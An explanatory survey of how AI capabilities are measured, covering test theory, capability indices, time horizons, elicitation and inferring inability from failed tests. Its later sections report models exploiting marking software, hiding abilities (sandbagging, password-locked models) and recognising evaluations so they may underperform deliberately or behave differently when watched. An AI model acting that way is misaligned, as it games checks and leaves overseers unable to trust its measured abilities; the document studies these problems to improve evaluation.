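Anyone who argues that test items require the same abilities as a real task needs some account of how an ability produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) call such an account a theory of capability. They argue in *Position* that people who treat a score as a measure of ability already rely on one, and that most leave it unstated. A score is evidence of ability only given a theory of how likely systems of different ability would have been to earn it. Psychologists and exam designers have developed several such theories, and the same answers can lead to different conclusions depending on which one is used.

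### From marks to abilities

Classical test theory dates from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory assumes that the errors in test scores average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score. If so, they cancel out over many items, and the unweighted average of the item scores is a good estimate of ability. Anyone who reports a model's benchmark accuracy as its ability is using this theory and assuming that every item is equally informative.

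Item response theory drops that last assumption. It posits a latent ability, which nobody observes directly, and gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers item i correctly:

P(correct on item i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. A higher difficulty bᵢ lowers the chance of success at every level of ability. The discrimination aᵢ measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If strong and weak test-takers get an item right about equally often, its discrimination is close to zero.

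Suppose that a test has two items, both of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. Model A answers only the first correctly and Model B answers only the second correctly, so both score 50%. The usual estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ that makes its answers most probable. For Model A, the probability of its two answers is

σ(2θ) × [1 − σ(0.5θ)]

and this is greatest when

2 = 2σ(2θ) + 0.5σ(0.5θ)

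The left side adds up the discriminations of the items that Model A got right. The right side is the average total for a model of ability θ. At θ = 0.86, the chances of success on the two items are 0.848 and 0.606, so the right side is 1.70 + 0.30 = 2. For Model B, the left side is 0.5, so the solution is θ = −0.86.

In effect, item response theory weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination. A model of ability 0 would average 1.25 on this weighted score, so Model A's score of 2 gives it an estimated ability above zero, and Model B's score of 0.5 gives it one below zero. The one item Model B got right is one that weak models often get right.

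Two answers are far too few to rely on, because the standard error of each estimate is about 1.3, which is larger than the estimate. The estimates also depend on what the tester assumes beforehand. Jo and Wilson fix their scale by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that assumption, the two estimates shrink to about +0.37 and −0.37.

Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. Let Sₖ be 1 if the test-taker has skill k and 0 if not, and let Qᵢₖ be 1 if item i requires that skill and 0 if not. When an item requires all of its skills together, the model multiplies across the skills:

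η = ∏ₖ Sₖ^Qᵢₖ

One missing skill that the item requires makes the product 0, and skills that it doesn't require have no effect. The probability of a correct answer is then

1 − sᵢ if η = 1, and gᵢ if η = 0

where sᵢ is the chance of a slip by someone who has the skills, and gᵢ is the chance of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't. Jo and Wilson's example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. If the chance of a slip is 0.1 and the chance of a guess is 0.25, a pupil who can only add will get it right a quarter of the time.

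Some items have several routes to the answer, and any one skill is enough. The rule for these is

η = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − Sₖ)^Qᵢₖ

Under this rule a pupil with one of the two skills gets the item right 90% of the time. So the tester has to know how the skills combine before she can infer anything about them from the answers.

A Bayesian skill network adds a graph, drawn by the designer, in which some skills depend on others. Each answer changes the estimated probability that the test-taker has each connected skill. A pupil who does long division correctly probably knows how to subtract, so a correct long-division answer raises the estimate for subtraction even if no item tests subtraction on its own.

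### Four theories applied to the same models

Jo and Wilson tried all four theories on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters. The models did eight tasks. Four came from LMEntry, a benchmark of elementary language skills such as choosing the word that rhymes with another. The other four came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on which language models once did worse than the average human rater. Each question appeared in 20 versions, with reworded instructions and, where relevant, reordered answer options.

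Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated some models that had similar accuracy, and it needed fewer questions, because the researchers used it to choose the most informative question at each step. (Other things being equal, a question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right.)

The two theories led to different assessments of some results. One Qwen model was equally accurate at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category and at recognising sarcasm. Its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the category task had harder questions. Question difficulty was estimated from the seven models' answers, so a different set of models could change the ability estimate.

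The diagnostic model and the skill network gave different estimates of the AI systems' social reasoning from the same answers. In both, recommending films and recognising sarcasm require social reasoning. The AI systems did badly at recommending films, and in the diagnostic model only weak social reasoning could explain that. The skill network also included world knowledge, which film recommendation requires too. Many of the failures could therefore be attributed to missing knowledge, and the estimate of social reasoning was markedly higher. The difference came from the researchers' choice of which skills to include.

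The experiment shows that the choice of theory can change a conclusion, but it doesn't show which theory is right, and Jo and Wilson don't claim that it does. One way to choose would be to test which theory best predicts answers to questions that weren't used to fit it. That would at least expose a theory that fits the old answers well by accident.

### Errors that don't average out

All of these theories assume that whatever ability doesn't explain is random. A tired student may misread one question and guess luckily on the next, and over a long exam the effects roughly cancel. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI systems are often systematic. A change of wording can shift a model's performance in the same direction every time. They add these effects to the classical equation:

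φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the item's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as the instructions before the question. Only the last term, εᵢ, is random.

Suppose a benchmark's style of wording lowers a model's accuracy from 55% to 50%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and less than 0.2 with 100,000, but the five-point error stays the same. A larger benchmark in the same style would just make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

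A benchmark usually contains each question in one wording, and the same people or the same software often wrote them all, so the effects of wording are unlikely to be independent from one question to the next. Jo and Wilson compared models' accuracy on the original questions with their accuracy on the rewordings and found differences of up to 15 percentage points. The direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, one Llama model did worse with the original wording, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model did better. Because the effect varied by model, it could also change their ranking. On a task about cause and effect, the smaller of the two Gemma models beat the larger one on the original questions but lost to it on the rewordings.

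These models are small, and stronger ones may vary less. In a preliminary test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were at most about eight points on film recommendation and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Averaging over many rewordings helps only if they resemble the ways people would naturally ask the question. Nobody knows the full range of those ways, and a language model's paraphrases will reflect its own style. Even a perfect sample of wordings would not remove the effects of settings and context. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in two harnesses is an extreme example of such an effect, and adding more questions would not remove it.

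Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators complete an Evaluation Card with four entries:

- what a higher score means
- whether the tasks have an internal structure, such as a set of skills that different questions share
- which sources of systematic variation the evaluator averaged over, and which she held fixed
- whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories

A company that reported only accuracy would have to write "average performance on these items" in the first entry, and readers could see how different that is from "reasoning". The fourth entry would show when the choice of theory matters, though an evaluator couldn't use the card to decide which theory to adopt.

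### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress are close relatives of item response theory. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The underlying method comes from Ho and colleagues, who, according to Zhu, put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. The method treats each whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question:

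expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Here Cₘ is the model's ability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose that two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. A model of ability 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark, and a model of ability 3 gets the same score on the hard one. The formula can assign them different abilities only because other models were tested on both benchmarks and did worse on the hard one, which determines the difference in difficulty.

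The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by giving fixed scores to reference models, so twice the index doesn't mean twice the ability. One number is probably enough for ranking models overall, since Zhu found a single dominant dimension in a similar set of benchmarks. It is less reliable for predicting how a model will do on a particular kind of task, where the pattern of scores across benchmarks added some information.

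Any fault in the underlying scores carries over into the index. If some of a benchmark's items reject correct answers, as in SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores will level off well below 100%. In the formula, scores approach 100% as ability rises, so that ceiling can only appear in the estimates as greater difficulty or lower ability.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

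P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The length t is the time the task takes a skilled person, not the time the model takes. The slope β is how quickly the probability of success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is 0 and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is again an item response model, except that each task's difficulty is set in advance from the time it takes a person.

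A model with a horizon of eight hours may not be able to do a day's work reliably. With a slope of 0.5, it would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

Estimates of a model's ability can depend heavily on how its attempts are scored. In June 2026, METR produced three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same behaviour: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed because METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated in different ways.

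The arithmetic of the curve helps explain such a range. Suppose that the slope is 0.5 and that a model's success rate on eight-hour tasks is 55%, 75% or 90%, depending on how the tester marks the disputed attempts. The equation then gives horizons of about 11, 37 and 168 hours. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, a moderate change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon, and the effect grows as the success rate approaches 100%. When a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, the curve reaches 50% at task lengths beyond most of the data, and a few disputed results can move that point a long way.

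When a model exploits the marking software instead of doing the task, counting the attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying would discard the attempt, because the model wasn't trying to do the task. If models cheat mainly on tasks that are too hard for them, discarding those attempts creates a different bias, because the remaining tasks would be the easier ones. To find out whether the model can do the disputed tasks, a tester would have to close the loophole and run them again.

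Working time also may not measure difficulty. A task may take a person eight hours because it contains one hard problem or several hundred easy steps. A long sequence of easy steps tests consistency. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices a mistake, will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. Both kinds of task count as equally difficult in a time horizon, so a model's horizon on one mixture of tasks may not apply to another.

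### Separating ability from model size

When one number explains most of the differences between models, it may mostly reflect their size (number of parameters) rather than their ability. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tries to separate the effect of size from abilities, using results for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

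Ordinary factor analysis, which Zhu also used, takes only the scores into account:

scores = weights × abilities + error

Kearns's structured capabilities model adds a second equation, which makes ability depend partly on size:

abilities = effect of size × log(number of parameters) + remainder

A score can't rise above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls far below the guessing rate, so equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in score near either limit. To allow for this, Kearns replaces each score B with log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], where c is the guessing rate.

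The ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor mostly reflected size, and suggests that the "general ability" some earlier researchers had found in language models did too.

The thesis's comparisons weaken that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version that transforms the scores but leaves out model size, and its three factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as in the full model. So transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor, and including size hardly affected the split. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask separately, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.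 Size therefore partly explains why models that do well on one subtask do well on others, but much of the correlation has some other source.

The new factors may not be separate abilities either. Kearns says the first covers simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and an intuition for meaning, and the third multi-step problems. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. Different abilities that emerge in turn would produce this pattern, but so would an analysis that had partly sorted the subtasks into easy, medium and hard.

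Kearns also tested the factors by prediction. For each subtask in turn, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining subtask to learn how those scores depended on the abilities, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for another method that compresses the scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. Some measure of ability clearly predicts better than size alone, but the structured model's advantage over the other method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that advantage comes from one subtask, on which both methods did badly.

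### Scales of demand

Factor analysis derives its dimensions from a particular collection of models and tests, so the dimensions can change when the collection does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the tasks and defines 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's beliefs. Each has a written scale from 0 to "5 or above", with example questions at every level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for arithmetic.

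The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings show what a benchmark demands, which gives a direct check on part of its construct validity. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning is also considerably demanding on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it for many reasons.

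To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level of demand at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so its ability doesn't change when newer models appear. It should also be stable when the mixture of questions changes. Llama's accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%. If a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

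The profiles for 15 models suggest that different abilities have different sources. Knowledge depended mainly on the size of the model. Models trained to reason at length were stronger in logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding minds, even when they were fairly small. A single index would merge these differences. (The result for understanding minds rests on only about 300 questions.)

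Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly. The predictor used the 18 ratings of the question's demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a language model trained further for this task, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives the chance that each method would assign a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it answered incorrectly. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

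| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Further-trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings have no clear advantage over a text-based method on familiar tasks, where that method can learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong. The ratings do better by comparison as the questions become less familiar. This is good evidence that they capture something general about difficulty, and such evidence could be used to decide between theories of capability. A model's average accuracy can't be used to predict which questions it will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

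The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks they were typically off by about four percentage points, compared with twelve for the further-trained language model. A user could therefore pass a question to a person whenever the predicted chance of success fell below a chosen threshold.

The method was least reliable for strong models on new tasks, where people most need it. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands, though they also point to a shortage of very hard questions. Several models had abilities above 5, where the scale stops distinguishing levels, so those figures are extrapolations,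 as a time horizon longer than nearly all the available tasks would be. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of ratings, from 5 to 10 and above, for questions that now share the top level.

One of the 18 scales, which Zhou and colleagues call volume, is closely related to METR's measure because it rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. They class it as extraneous, because ten easy sums take longer than one but require no better arithmetic. Their approach can therefore distinguish a long, easy task from a short, hard one. They have tested it only on written questions whose answers software can mark, not on the projects lasting hours or days for which METR's horizon was designed.

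## Searching for hidden ability and inferring inability from failure

A statistical model estimates a system's ability from its answers alone. If the system lacked a tool, misread the instructions or ran out of computation, the estimate will be too low, and better statistics won't correct it. Testers therefore treat a result as a lower bound on what the system can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and the most the system could do within stated limits on money, time and technique.

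A lower bound on a model's ability can be too high if it is the best score from many prompts. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 59% by luck. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

An upper bound on ability is a level that the model can't exceed under any set-up within those limits. Only a failed search for a set-up that does better can support such a bound. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead use the term for the best an agent achieves with ample resources and some human help. Under the definition used here, that is a lower bound, because a better attempt might achieve more.

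### How much elicitation raises scores

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training would. AISI lists techniques ranging from better prompts to groups of models that criticise each other's work. The gains depend on the technique, the model and the task.

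Changing the prompt is the easiest way to search for hidden ability. Jo and Wilson's rewordings changed the accuracy of small models by up to 15 percentage points, sometimes lowering it. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the experimenters asked it to report any difficulty and then continue. It also used more computation in every comparison, so the request may have helped mainly by making the agent reason for longer. The better performance could also have caused the extra computation, because an agent that reaches more levels has more of the game to play.

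Tools usually come as part of a harness, and the harness can greatly affect results, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest harness, the model alternated between planning and acting. In another, it wrote a full plan before acting. The most elaborate harness divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

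On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and the difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest harness also had different tools from the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of organising the work differently. Even if the three harnesses were equally good, the best score would exceed the worst by a few points by chance.

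Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the defective runs excluded, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most on the harder questions, but GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. So testers can't assume the elicitation gap will close as models improve. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

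More computation per answer has produced some of the clearest gains. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and most tests limit how many a model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that the answer had been saved.

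Scores on advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit.

The effect on time horizons was larger. For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

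In these cybersecurity tests, the models were told when they had succeeded. A hacker gets similar feedback, since an attack either works or doesn't, but a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis may not learn for weeks whether it was right. AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, so the longer horizons may not carry over to jobs where it can't.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

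A tester can also train the model further, but then she has to ask whether the training brought out an ability or created one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* approaches this question by limiting how much training can change the model. The researchers trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters and compared the result with training all of them.

Suppose a model scores 30% before training and 80% after full training. Training just 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of such a gap, which here would mean a score of 55%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of it, which would mean a score of 77.5%. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. It's hard to see how a complex new skill could fit into that, so the model probably had most of what it needed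 already. However, these percentages are measured relative to full training, which may itself leave some abilities hidden.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model takes from its training in bits. Before the model learns from each example, it assigns a probability p to the correct answer, and the cost of that answer is −log₂ p. A model that gives the correct answer one chance in four pays 2 bits, and a model that is certain of it pays nothing. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how much each example cost above the average cost of new questions once training is over:

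EDL = Σᵢ (costᵢ − final average cost)

Two models might both start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question. After 1,000 examples, both have a loss of 0.2 bits. One reached that loss after a single example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The other improved steadily throughout, and its EDL is about 900 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model had far more to learn.

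*Bits That Count* reports the same contrast in real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance, and sometimes a single example was enough. A low EDL is evidence that the model already had the ability only if its final score is also high, because a model that learns nothing from its training also has an EDL near zero.

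The distinction matters for misuse because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that the model already has, but would need much more of both to teach it a new one.

### What a failed test shows

Suppose that a model fails a task in 20 independent attempts. If its chance of success is p each time, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. This equals 5% when

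p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 14%. But a model with a success rate of 1% would fail all 20 attempts 82% of the time, and someone who made 100 attempts with it would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

More failed attempts lower the upper bound on a model's success rate, and 300 straight failures put it below 1%. But the bound holds only for the set-up tested. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million could have recorded thousands of failures without learning that some of the models could finish with more tokens.

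The bound also holds only for the model tested, and published failures often concern models that others have surpassed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models in 12,668 academic papers with the best model available to the public when the researchers ran their tests. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests, the lag was only 3.52 points, so its true size is uncertain. Either way, readers who take such a paper as evidence about AI in general will tend to underestimate the best systems.

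To conclude that a model lacks an ability, a tester needs to know the detection rate d. This is the chance that her whole search, across all its prompts, tools, budgets and training runs, would have found the ability if the model had it. Let π be the probability she gave to the ability beforehand. If the search never credits a model with an ability it lacks, then

P(ability | search failed) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

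Suppose she starts with π at 0.5. A failed search with a detection rate of 70% lowers the probability to 0.23, and one with a detection rate of 95% lowers it to 0.05. If she started at 0.9 instead, because an earlier version of the model had come close to succeeding, the search with the 95% detection rate would lower it to only 0.31.

A 95% detection rate differs from the 95% confidence in the earlier calculation, though the two are easy to confuse. A tester can get the confidence level by counting attempts, but she can't get the detection rate that way, however many attempts she makes in one set-up.

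Uncertainty about the detection rate considerably weakens the conclusion that the ability is absent. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that her search was thorough, with a detection rate of 95%, or that an unnoticed mistake reduced the rate to 20%. The average is 57.5%, so if she started at even odds that the system has the ability, a failure lowers that probability to 0.30. About 94% of the remaining probability comes from the case in which a mistake spoiled the search. She would gain more by checking the search for mistakes than by slightly improving the thorough version.

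### Estimating the detection rate

One way to estimate a detection rate is to search for abilities that somebody has hidden on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced models for this purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later found that prompting did not reliably recover hidden abilities, but training on the tested task recovered full performance every time, even with a single worked example.

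That is encouraging, but the main round of the exercise had only two models with hidden abilities. Recovering both abilities is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 22%, and Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate the rate from so few cases. Both models also came from the same original model, and planted abilities may be easier to bring out than those a model hides for other reasons. Training sometimes also improved models that had nothing hidden, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

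Another approach is to search for the same model's abilities in several ways and compare the results. *ReCreate* (2026) reports on one model in five harnesses designed by people. The model solved 184 software issues in at least one harness, but only 52 in all five. It solved 147 of the 184, or 80%, in the best harness, and between 55% and 65% in each of the others. These percentages probably overstate how much of the model's ability each harness detects, because the model might solve still more issues in a sixth. Some of the differences between harnesses will also be due to luck, since a second run in the same harness would produce a few new solutions too.

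Testers can also check whether more effort still raises scores. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which extra computation stops helping models solve harder tasks. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the search was incomplete. Scores that have levelled off are better evidence of inability, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on time or on the number of turns can cause this even when the model could have done better. A different prompt or tool might also raise scores at every budget.

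Failures with trivial causes also lower the detection rate. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a CAPTCHA or a website's rate limit may stop an agent. The pass rate alone won't show why the agent failed. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* recommends reading the record of what the agent did, which can expose software bugs and signs of weak elicitation. The tester can then fix the problem and run the task again. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an evaluation network, includes elicitation experiments as part of running a test.

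None of these methods gives a reliable number for a new model and a new task. They are better at showing that a search was poor than that it was good.

### Models that recognise tests

A search may also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models could often tell that they were being tested, and larger models were better at this.

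*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models for signs that they can recognize tests. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers each model computes while reading a prompt. In all six models, the best probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

This shows that the models register some difference between the prompts, but the difference need not be that one is a test. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares arithmetic problems from GSM8K with real conversations from WildChat. A probe could tell most of these prompts apart just by detecting arithmetic.

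Recognising a test also matters only if it changes what the model does. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. That finding is reassuring, but it doesn't cover models that recognise a test without saying so. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

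A capability test can still work when the model recognises that it is being tested. The tester wants to see the model's best performance, and the model may provide it, just as students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. But the model could instead underperform deliberately, and its failures would then be poor evidence of inability.

Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable to the model recognising them, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

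Someone testing for an ability can include this risk in the detection rate. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would have recognized the test and hidden the ability completely, a detection rate of 95% falls to 85.5%. If she started at even odds, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed search is then 0.13 instead of 0.05. She may be able to reduce the risk if she has access to the model's internal computation. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it acted in a test as it did with real users.

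### Whether any test can establish inability

Some researchers doubt that behavioural tests can ever establish that a system lacks an ability, because there are always untried conditions, including some that depend on techniques nobody has invented. On this view, a failed search can at most justify a low probability that the system has the ability. That probability depends on how likely the search was to find the ability if it existed, which testers can only guess.

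Others think that if a model still fails after training on the task itself, a hidden ability is unlikely enough to rule out for practical purposes. *When can we trust model evaluations?* defends a version of this view by examining what each kind of test assumes. A test without any training assumes that the model is trying to do well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, assumes that the model will sometimes succeed by itself, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never succeeding in 1,000 attempts.

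Training on worked solutions avoids that problem because the tester supplies the successful examples. The essay argues that a model would need a detailed understanding of its own training to resist such training, and that we can probably trust these tests until AI systems are well beyond human ability. Taylor and colleagues' results fit this argument, though they cover only two models.

However, someone has to supply the solutions. Nobody can do so for an unsolved scientific problem, and a safety team may not want to produce them for making a pathogen. Training on other tasks is a poor substitute, since it failed to bring out the hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' exercise. *When can we trust model evaluations?* suggests training the model on weak solutions and then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This helps only if the weak solutions are close enough to good ones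 for the model to discover the remaining improvements.

The effort involved is also an obstacle. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares training a model for a particular capability with prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version that follows instructions without the usual refusals. Prompting is more convenient because a developer can test many capabilities with the same helpful-only model, whereas training has to be repeated for each one. A developer who has to rule out dozens of dangerous capabilities will be tempted to rely on prompting, even though it is a weaker way to search for them.

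The sceptics are right about the claim that a model can't do something under any conditions, but a regulator rarely needs a claim that strong. She may only need to know whether an amateur with a few thousand dollars could get the model to do it this year. If a skilled team with a much larger budget has trained the model on good examples of the task and still failed, she has a strong reason to think the amateur would fail too. The comparison is less convincing if the likely attacker is a government, or if the team couldn't train on the real task. AISI uses elicitation experiments to make such comparisons, matching the techniques it tries to the skills and resources of different attackers.

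A conclusion that a model lacks an ability can also go out of date, which matters to developers who rely on inability arguments in their safety cases. METR (2024) proposed adding a safety margin for improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that outsiders might make after stealing the model's parameters. The price of computation is also falling, so amateurs may later be able to afford searches that only large organisations can afford now. A developer can repeat the search later. If the result changes, it can restrict access to a model it still controls, but it can't take back parameters it has published.

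## Experiments on how a model produces its answers

A model that passes every test may still fail on the next case, because different processes can produce the same correct answers. Suppose two programs add pairs of two-digit numbers. The first looks up each answer in a table that covers all 8,100 possible pairs. The second adds the units, carries a ten if needed, and then adds the tens. Both programs are always right, so they give identical results on any test with two-digit numbers. But the first can't add 136 and 259, because its table has no entry for that pair, while the second can repeat the same steps with the hundreds.

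The program that carries digits follows a general procedure that works in every case of the task, while the table is a shortcut that works only in some. Someone who only adds two-digit numbers can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the tested cases to predict performance on a new kind of case.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that people evaluate systems to predict how they will perform later. He imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that can beat a world champion but loses to an amateur. If a person beat the champion, we would confidently expect her to beat the amateur too, because we know how human chess skill develops. We lack that knowledge about a machine, so the same inference needs separate evidence.

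### Controls from research on animals and children

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and the horse failed. Hans had been reacting to small movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. Pfungst's test worked because it removed the cue without changing the arithmetic.

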